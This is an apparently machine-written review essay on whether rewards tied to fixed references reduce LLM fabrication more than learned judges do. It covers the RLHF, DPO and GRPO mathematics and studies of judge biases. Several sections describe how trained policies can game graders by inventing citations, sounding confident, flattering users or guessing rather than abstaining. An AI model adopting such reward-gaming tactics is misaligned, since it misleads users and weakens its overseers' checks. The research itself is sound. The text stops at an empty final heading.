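# Whether rewards tied to fixed references reduce fabrication more than learned judges do

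## Fabrication, rewards and references: what is being compared

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Developers then train the model further, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some graders are models trained to judge answers. Others compare the answer with something fixed, such as a known solution or a set of documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training with both kinds of grader as ordinary stages in making current chat models. Models trained this way still make facts up, but some researchers argue that they do so less often when the grader uses a fixed reference.

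Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The right date is in autumn. Suppose a developer is training a model on this question, and the model gives three different replies: the correct autumn date, "15 June", and "I don't know".

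A learned judge that receives only the question and the reply cannot tell the correct date from the invented one unless its weights happen to store the birthday. Both dates are well formed and relevant, so both may score well, while "I don't know" may score worse because it is unhelpful. An answer key gives 1 to the correct date and 0 to the other two replies. The document check in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reply 0 if it contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. The correct date and "I don't know" both get 1. The invented date, 15 June, gets 0 if one of the documents gives the birthday and 1 if none does.

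So the two graders that use fixed references agree about the fabrication when the documents cover it, but disagree about the admission of ignorance.

### What counts as fabrication

Fabrication means stating invented or unsupported specifics, such as a date, a quotation or a citation, as if one knew them. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of one man's dissertation. Each gave a different title, year and university, and none got the title or the year right.

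Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination" instead, with several different meanings. Kalai and colleagues use it for a plausible falsehood, which they treat as a special case of error, so a misspelling is an error but not a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count a wrong answer as hallucination if it is consistent with the model's training data. For example, if a model whose training data stop in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, "Tokyo" is wrong but matches what the model learned. The same model would be hallucinating if it described the unique collection of novels at Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, because it would be making the description up.

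Researchers also classify hallucinations by what they conflict with. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the text that the user supplied, even if it is true. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model that replies "Paris" when asked what the document says. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) makes the same point with a text that misdates the founding of Google. The definition of an *extrinsic* hallucination has changed. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), which dealt with tasks like summarisation, defined it as output that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, and noted that such output may well be correct. Bang and colleagues redefine it as output inconsistent with the model's training data. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead distinguishes factuality hallucination from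 faithfulness hallucination. Bang and colleagues object that this scheme has no place for consistency with the training data, which is what separates the Tokyo answer from the bookshop example.

Fabrication overlaps most with extrinsic hallucination. But the training-data definition is nearly unusable for comparing rewards, since a grader almost never has access to the training corpus. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that even quizzes without supplied documents test extrinsic hallucination only if the training data contained the answers, which nobody has generally established. In practice, experimenters count claims that are wrong or that their documents don't support, and report the share as a hallucination rate, which includes both the Tokyo and Storyhouse examples.

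The two error rates also use different denominators. For long answers, Chen and colleagues divide the number of incorrect claims by the number of claims they extract from the text. For short questions, they divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, including those the model declined. A model can lower either rate without learning any new facts, by leaving out doubtful claims or declining more often. That may be enough for someone worried about fabrication, but it doesn't show that the model knows more.

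### How training on a reward works

The model in training is called the policy. It receives a prompt $x$ and writes an answer $y$; the grader returns a number $r(x,y)$, the reward; and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that rewards rise on average. Left alone, this process can drag a model a long way from the fluent, capable system it started as. The usual objective, as Lambert sets it out, therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

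$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{start}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The literature calls the frozen copy the "reference model", a term unrelated to reference answers. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one lets it move further to increase its reward. The choice of $\beta$ can change what the policy learns from a reward. In one of their comparisons, Chen and colleagues found that with $\beta$ at 0.001 the policy wrote very short answers, which had few errors because they contained little information. With $\beta$ at 0.003, the answers stayed informative.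 Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the KL penalty altogether.

Where does the reward come from? In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, to those choices. The standard assumption is that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

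$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights $\theta$ to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$, averaged over all the comparisons. Here $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. A one-point lead in score corresponds to a 73% chance of being the preferred answer, and a two-point lead to 88%.

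This formula accounts for truth only through the raters' preferences. If they preferred a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the reward model learns to score the false one higher. No particular score means "correct", because adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It takes less work to skip the fitting and prompt a general-purpose language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers. Reward models and LLM judges together make up the class of learned judges.

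Two algorithms recur in the experiments on fabrication. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{start}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

which falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. DPO is indifferent to who did the choosing. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, exploits this: one set of runs labels the pairs with a judge's verdicts and a control labels them by exact match to known answers, with the algorithm and the data held fixed. Few experiments isolate the reward so cleanly.

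Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works from scores instead of pairs. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, the grader scores each, and every answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. (The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and usually includes the KL penalty.) Suppose the policy answers the birthday question eight times, giving one correct date, five wrong dates and two replies of "I don't know". Suppose also, for illustration, that a learned judge gives 0.7 to any date and 0.3 to "I don't know". The advantages are as follows.

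| Grader | Correct date (1 reply) | Wrong dates (5 replies) | "I don't know" (2 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge, scores as supposed | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Answer key | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Document check, birthday in the documents | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Document check, documents silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The judge's row is based on invented scores, so it is not evidence about real judges. The other rows follow from the scoring rules. Training with an answer key discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong date, while training with a document check that covers the question encourages it. When the documents do not cover the question, all eight replies get the same score, so training on this prompt does not change the policy.

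Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly every answer fails, such as those about obscure facts. Lambert discusses this bias and a variant of GRPO that omits the division. Without the division, the one correct date under the answer key would get an advantage of +0.88 instead of +2.65. If that date was a lucky guess, the standard formula reinforces it about three times as strongly as the variant would.

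### What the grader compares, and who does the comparing

Rewards differ in what the answer is compared with and in who, or what, makes the comparison. People often conflate these two differences by describing the choice as one between "learned" and "verifiable" rewards.

In *VerifyBench*, a test set for graders, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use notation that separates whether a reward uses a reference from whether it is learned or rule-based. They write a reference-free reward as $R_\varphi(q,r)$, a function of the question and the response, and a reference-based one as $R_\varphi(q,gt,r)$, which adds the ground-truth answer. In both cases, $\varphi$ can stand for learned weights or hand-written rules.

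The common labels blur the distinction between fixed references and learned judges. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines that method as training on automatically checkable signals instead of models of human preference. Its examples include unit tests for code, exact matches for mathematics and retrieval-based checks for citations, but retrieval-based checks commonly need a language model to read the search results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, discusses LLM verifiers that have a reference answer, LLM judges that have none, and rubrics under one heading. That grouping makes sense for sorting methods by who does the grading, but for fabrication it is more natural to sort them by what information the grader has.

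| Grader | Compares the answer with | Makes the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A known answer | A fixed program |
| Reference answer plus LLM matcher | A known answer | A language model |
| Document check | Supplied or retrieved documents | Usually a language model |
| Rubric | Weighted criteria, which may or may not contain facts | Usually a language model, sometimes a program |
| Reference-free judge | Nothing beyond the question | A reward model or a language model |

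Chen and colleagues' document check is both learned and reference-based. A search program picks the eight most relevant passages from web pages collected in advance, and the language model Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. Qwen3-32B can misread a passage, but the passages come from outside both it and the policy, and their content does not change as the policy becomes more persuasive.

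A language model can apply a reference answer more accurately than a fixed program. Yan and colleagues collected 2,000 answers, half of them right according to human annotators, and tested how well various graders could tell right from wrong when given the reference answer. A widely used matching program, math-verify, was correct on 67% overall and on under 52% where the answer was free text, while a program that rejected everything would have scored 50%. The language model gpt-oss-120b was correct on 96%. All the graders they tested made errors, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell to 88% on a second set of answers over which strong models had disagreed.

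Rubrics can fall under more than one entry in the table's first column. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, each of which a grader marks as met or not met. The usual formula, given by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adds the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights. A criterion such as "gives the year as 2001" gives the grader a fact to check, while "explains the background clearly" requires the grader to rely on an impression. Some designs mark this difference explicitly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), every criterion has its own reference object and a tag that sends it to either a program or an LLM judge, so a single rubric can occupy several rows of the table. According to *A Cheap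 Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), extending rewards to open-ended questions in this way makes them depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, the program or model that applies the criteria.

A judge that is given no reference but must commit to its own answer before grading fits the table badly, because it creates its own reference. When Zhou had a judge do this on school mathematics, its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) fell from 72% to about 1%. On mathematics the judge can solve, this works nearly as well as having the answer key. On the birthday question, it would probably reject 15 June, since its own guess would seldom be the same date, but it would reject the true date for the same reason.

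### The argument for references

The case for tying rewards to something fixed has four steps.

1. A judge without access to the facts pays for plausibility.
2. Training exploits this, so the policy's false answers become more plausible.
3. A fixed reference does not pay for plausible falsehood.
4. So a model trained against a reference fabricates less than one trained against a learned judge.

The first step has a structural basis, which Zhou states most directly: a judge with no reference answer can assess only whether an answer looks right. Measurements also support this step. For example, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that attaching a plausible explanation to a wrong answer cut the rate at which 14 judges rejected it by about 13 percentage points on average. The second step is a claim about optimisation, and it can fail even when the first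 holds, if the policy has little room to drift or makes few errors to begin with.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The fourth also assumes that what a model learns from the training questions carries over to the ones users ask, which may differ greatly, as algebra problems do from questions about people's birthdays. A reference can reward plausible falsehoods, or at least fail to discourage them, in three ways.

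A reward tied to a fixed answer key can encourage guessing. If "I don't know" scores nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. The key doesn't reward false answers themselves, but it rewards the habit of guessing, which produces them. Tu and colleagues report that training on checkable rewards tends to turn abstentions into assertive errors.

A check for contradictions cannot catch an invented claim that the documents do not mention. For a one-line reply, this produces a tie, as in the table of advantages above. A long biography is a worse case, because it can include an invented prize or quotation among twenty sentences that the documents support and still receive the full reward. Rubrics have the same gap wherever their criteria omit a type of error.

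The verifier can also wrongly credit an answer that should fail when checked against the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate verifiers with the majority verdict of three stronger models, criterion by criterion. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice, gave credit that the majority withheld in 10% of its judgements on medical questions and 20% on scientific ones. GPT-5 did so in about 4% of its judgements in both fields.

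## What learned judges reward when they cannot check the facts

In the birthday example, the learned judge scored the invented date no higher than the true one. The argument for references begins with a stronger claim, that when a judge cannot check the facts, features unrelated to truth decide the score, and a false answer can have those features as easily as a true one. Researchers test this without training a policy, by changing how an answer is presented to a fixed judge and counting how often the verdict changes.

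Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write the verdict as a function of three things:

$$J = f(Q, Z, C)$$

Here $Q$ is how well each answer does the task, $Z$ stands for irrelevant features of the answers such as tone or length, and $C$ is the surrounding context. A judge makes an *error* when it misestimates $Q$, for instance by failing to notice that 15 June is wrong. It has a *bias* when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically shift its verdicts while $Q$ stays the same, for instance when it prefers 15 June because a citation follows it. An error can make two answers look equally good, and then even a small bias can decide between them.

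Five biases matter most for fabrication. The examples below use the same paper's sample question, whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

| Bias | What the judge rewards | Lower-scoring answer | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (sycophancy) | Siding with the user, right or wrong | "No, 0.9 is larger." | "You're right, it's 0.11." |
| Confident wording | Firm statements over hedged ones | "I think it's 0.9." | "It is certainly 0.11." |
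| Invented authority | A citation or expert, real or not | "0.9." | "0.11 (*Handbook of Decimals*, p. 40)." |
| Length and detail | More words or more specifics | "0.9." | "0.11, which has two decimal places to 0.9's one." |
| Persuasive explanation | A coherent reason for the answer | "0.11." | "0.11, because 11 is more than 9." |

### Agreement with the user

Much of the discussion of agreement with users starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which first examined the human choices used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset published by Anthropic, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more authoritative or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs,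 about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although authoritativeness was sometimes more predictive. Being more truthful also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

Their second experiment tested directly whether judges prefer a true answer to one that agrees with the user. A user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. One answer agrees in a persuasive paragraph, and the other corrects the user, either in one sentence such as "I don't think that's right" or in a paragraph explaining the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeing answer to the one-sentence correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred the explained correction,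 but on the hardest of eight difficulty levels it still chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Five crowdworkers per pair also compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction, without being allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares a paragraph with a sentence, and length and detail could explain much of the result. The agreeing paragraphs were also unusually good, because a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 versions of each and another reward model picked the best. The 45% figure is more informative, since both answers were full paragraphs. Difficulty here was the probability Claude 2, a closely related model, gave to the misconception being true, so the hardest level contains the claims it was least certain about, such as that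 the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model did worst where its information was probably weakest, as the first step of the argument predicts. The crowdworkers' mistakes are evidence about persuasion more than flattery, because the misconceptions were not their own.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test to the human choices by checking whether people prefer agreement when it is wrong to agree. An LLM judge rated answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The paper then subtracts the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the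 public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

In hh-rlhf the gap was larger for valid factual claims (14.5 points) than for invalid moral or interpersonal ones (3.4 points), so much of the preference for agreement was for agreeing with people who were right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was much larger in Chatbot Arena (23.4 points) and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Human raters therefore do not always favor flattery, and how much they do depends on who they are and what they are asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on a dataset full of deserved agreement could still wrongly learn to associate agreement itself with reward.

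### Confidence, citations and detail

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward scores. They took answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and made two copies of each that differed only in an added line stating a confidence score, chosen at random from 7 to 10 out of 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. A reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can also serve as a reward model, both consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for answers that the test set labels as the worse of a pair. A policy trained against such a model would gain reward by claiming to be sure, whether or not it was.

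Zhou, Huang and colleagues cover more biases and more judges with JudgeBiasBench, their set of 4,504 altered pairs. They started with pairs of answers in which people had marked one as better. For biases of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the feature in question from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A stronger model then discarded pairs in which the worse answer seemed to have become the better. The measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

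$$\mathrm{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

The rate, averaged over twelve biases, ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. The table below shows some of the results for the biases relevant to fabrication. The last two rows are reward models and the others are LLM judges.

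| Judge | Length | Citations | Confident wording | Agreement | Specific detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 35.3% | 39.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 26.9% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 21.4% | 12.4% | 28.1% | 16.6% | 26.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 7.9% |

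These rates overstate the harm for the best judges, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Over all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of more than 21 points. For the better of the two reward models in the table, the difference between the two counts was not statistically significant, so most of the changes in its 11.4% overall rate may be close calls.

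In JudgeBiasBench, the "better" answer is the one people preferred, which may not be the true one. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested more directly whether judges prefer true answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had a language model rewrite both the right and the wrong answers. In one test, the model added fabricated citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer and kept the right one plain. In another, it made the wrong answer sound certain and the right one hesitant.

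Confident wording in the wrong answers had little effect on the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 99% of the time, gpt-oss-120b about 92% and Gemma 4 26B about 93%. When fake scholarship backed the wrong answers, the three models' accuracy was 79%, 71% and 51%, which put Gemma close to the 50% expected from guessing. Ignorance of the subject can hardly explain Gemma's drop, since both tests draw on the same set of questions and Gemma did well when the wrong answers merely sounded sure.

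Other evidence from the same month points the opposite way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared seven LLM judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To correct for the close calls that affect the bias sensitivity rate, they sent each unaltered prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed when they added a cue. They also recorded the direction of each effect. When they attached an invented citation to the worse answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose that answer 12 percentage points more often, but all five LLM judges from 2026 chose it less often, by 14 to 36 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewarded padding, whereas the 2026 judges marked down a better answer that had been padded.

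The two results may differ because the fakes differ. Lukassen and colleagues appended fake citations in brackets, and some were absurd, such as a remark by Nelson Mandela supporting an answer about a bird leaving its nest. Yin and colleagues had fake citations and jargon written into answers that many people already believe. Strong judges now seem to penalise clumsy fakes, but well-made ones still work. This gives little protection in training, because a policy can try many kinds of fake and reinforcement learning will favour whichever scores best.

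### Explanations that sound right

The tests so far make an answer look better. An explanation also argues for the answer, and its effect is harder to classify because a good explanation is real evidence that the answer is right. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that both the fluency and the factual accuracy of a chain of reasoning influenced judges. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges could make some use of the reasoning as evidence, but reasoning that looked high-quality still misled them. A judge that ignored detail and reasoning altogether would lose useful information.

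*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* measures the cost and the benefit together. The judges see an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation, and have no reference answer. Plain explanations cut the 14 judges' rejection of wrong answers by the 13 percentage points mentioned earlier, but they also cut the rejection of right answers, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The authors separate two possible causes with signal detection theory:

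$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(R)\big]$$

$W$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, $R$ is the share of right answers it rejects, and $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily, whether right or wrong. Explanations lowered $c$ by about 0.4 and left $d'$ roughly unchanged.

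Favoring explained answers is a milder failure than favoring false ones, since an explanation helps a true answer about as much as a false one. It may still encourage fabrication, because "I don't know" contains no answer to explain and so falls further behind when a judge scores explained answers higher.

Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques were no better on average than plain justifications at getting judges to accept wrong answers. Even on easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer correctly themselves, persuasive explanations cut their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Generic filler did not have this effect, which suggests that an explanation has to support the specific answer to sway a judge. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations.

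All of these experiments except the study of human choices use deliberately altered text, usually changed so that the cue and the truth favor different answers. In ordinary text they often favor the same answer, because people who know a subject tend to give more detail and cite more sources. Altered pairs are therefore weak evidence of how often a judge goes wrong on everyday text. They are better evidence of what would happen if training produced the cues without the quality, as it might.

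### How far a judge can be corrected

JudgeBiasBench supports using a stronger judge, as the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than three times that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Progress since then is less clear. Lukassen and colleagues found that, on average across twelve tests, cues changed 14.0% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, 8.7% of GPT-4o's and 9.7% for the median judge of 2026. The order of the answers, once a notorious weakness, hardly affects the newest judges, but emotional tone and citations affect them at least as much as they affected GPT-4o.

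Other replies keep the judge and change its instructions or its training.

| Remedy | Judge | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | Accuracy against invented authority | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| Warning about the bias | Gemma 4 26B | Accuracy against invented authority | 51.0% | 74.8% |
| Critique of its own verdict | Claude Opus 4.6 | Accuracy against invented authority | 78.8% | 84.4% |
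| Critique of its own verdict | Gemma 4 26B | Accuracy against invented authority | 51.0% | 65.6% |
| Training on biased examples | Qwen2.5-7B, as LLM judge | Bias sensitivity rate | 26.9% | 10.8% |
| Training on biased examples | Llama-3.1-8B, as reward model | Bias sensitivity rate | 31.2% | 9.3% |

The first four rows come from Yin and colleagues. Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, but it worked poorly against invented authority. Of the 106 such cases that Claude Opus 4.6 initially got wrong, self-critique corrected 28 and an advance warning corrected 62. Typically, the judge recognized in its critique that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Naming the bias also helped. When the same judge was asked only to look for "any systematic bias", its score rose from 78.8%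 to 80.8%. A developer who does not know which bias the policy will exploit can expect something closer to this smaller gain.

Zhou and colleagues cut the bias sensitivity rate by more than half by training on biased examples, but this seems to have taught the judge to penalize the cues rather than ignore them. After the training, the Llama reward model was right on 77.2% of the unaltered pairs and 83.7% of the altered ones, whereas a judge that ignored the cues would do about equally well on both. Penalizing the cues raises accuracy here because the style cues are always on the worse answer, but it can lower accuracy when a cue is on the better one. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the median typed decision model was right 66% of the time without citations, 81% with an invented citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. Training with a judge like this might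 lead a policy to stop citing sources, including real ones.

Calibration is a further reply, and the word covers two different things. Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model on copies of each answer with high and low stated confidence, using the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,\text{high}) - r(y_c,\text{low})\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(r(y_r,\text{low}) - r(y_r,\text{high})\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the answer people chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. It worked: the retrained model preferred low confidence on rejected answers, and was about as good as before at ranking answers with no confidence line. But the labels are still preferences. If raters had chosen 15 June over "I don't know", the calibrated model would learn to reward stating 15 June with high confidence.

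The other kind of calibration concerns the judge's own probabilities, which are well calibrated if verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that better-calibrated typed decision models were not less biased. Low confidence was still a useful warning in most of their tests. In those tests, cues overturned 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 and 3% of those above 0.9. But emotional tone, and citations on the better answer, overturned even confident verdicts.

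Some remedies make the judge do more work before it decides. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges of summaries write notes quoting the source document, then score from those notes alone, without editing them. This made verdicts markedly less sensitive to misleading labels. But the method needs a source document, so it is already a step towards using a reference. Telling the image judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers that came with explanations by 25% on average, and having them solve the question first raised it by 13%. The results varied widely, from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model under the conservative instruction to a loss of 1 point for another.

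### From a biased verdict to a trained model

Nearly all these measurements count changed verdicts, but reinforcement learning uses scores, which a cue can move without changing the verdict. When the cue was an invented citation, a claimed majority, a swap of the answers or an emotional tone, the median typed decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Even much smaller shifts could matter in GRPO. Suppose the policy gives eight wrong birthdays, and a judge scores seven of them 0.70 and the eighth, which comes with an invented source, 0.71. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, the eighth reply gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the one correct date got from the answer key in the earlier example. GRPO would also magnify random differences of this size, but those would tend to cancel out over many prompts,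 unlike a consistent bonus for invented sources.

Whether a policy finds such a bonus depends on what it can produce and how strongly training optimizes for the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a judge's selections without training the policy. They drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic and used the Claude 2 reward model to select the best. Selection reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always picks a truthful answer if there is one.

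Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained policies and found a smaller effect. From 3,602 values, such as empathy and social harmony, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers, and wrote rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each one. After 1,000 steps of GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B, policies trained with the values emphasised agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with them suppressed. When the values were picked at random, the difference was sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

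## What training on human preferences did to factual accuracy

The argument for fixed references assumes that learned judges reward plausible falsehoods and that models learn to exploit this during training. The longest record of training with such judges comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the assumption is right, RLHF should make false answers more common, or at least more convincing. Studies since 2022 provide stronger evidence that it makes them more convincing than that it makes them more common.

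### Fewer inventions, worse calibration

One of the earliest results was favourable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of its outputs, and then trained the language model to score well on that reward model. The resulting model, InstructGPT, made up information in 21% of its outputs on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also did better on the TruthfulQA benchmark, except in its smallest version, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

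The comparison covers both the imitation stage and the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the reward contributed. A contractor rating a summary can check it against the source text, but most open questions don't come with one. InstructGPT still invented things when answering open questions. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it attributed a theory to "some experts" before conceding that no hard evidence supported it.

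Training on human preferences can also make a model less assertive. The contractors had instructions to reward humility about uncertain matters, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody can accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction partly caused this hedging. A learned judge therefore need not favour confident replies if developers ask the raters to value something else.

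OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was significantly worse. The model did about equally well on exams before and after RLHF, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose a lot, although OpenAI did not check its RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. Post-training doesn't seem to have removed knowledge, but it made the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether its answers were right, which accuracy figures don't measure.

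Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this loss in five newer open models by comparing each base model with its instruction-tuned version on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted near-certain errors, defined as wrong answers that the model gave an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each made 38 to 104 such errors and the tuned models 560 to 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

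That ratio exaggerates the change, because the tuned models were also near-certain about many more right answers. As a share of all near-certain answers, errors rose from 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones, which still makes confidence a much less reliable way to filter answers. Repeated sampling helps little, since 68% of the tuned models' near-certain errors came back unchanged. Overall accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points.

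Training on human preferences is at most one cause of this. The tuned models had also been trained by imitation, and some by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Huang and colleagues studied a family of models whose intermediate versions were published. They found that imitation training made the model less uncertain, and that preference training then widened the lead of whichever answer the model favoured. Tu and colleagues also describe models losing calibration when trained with checkable rewards.

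### Longer answers with more errors

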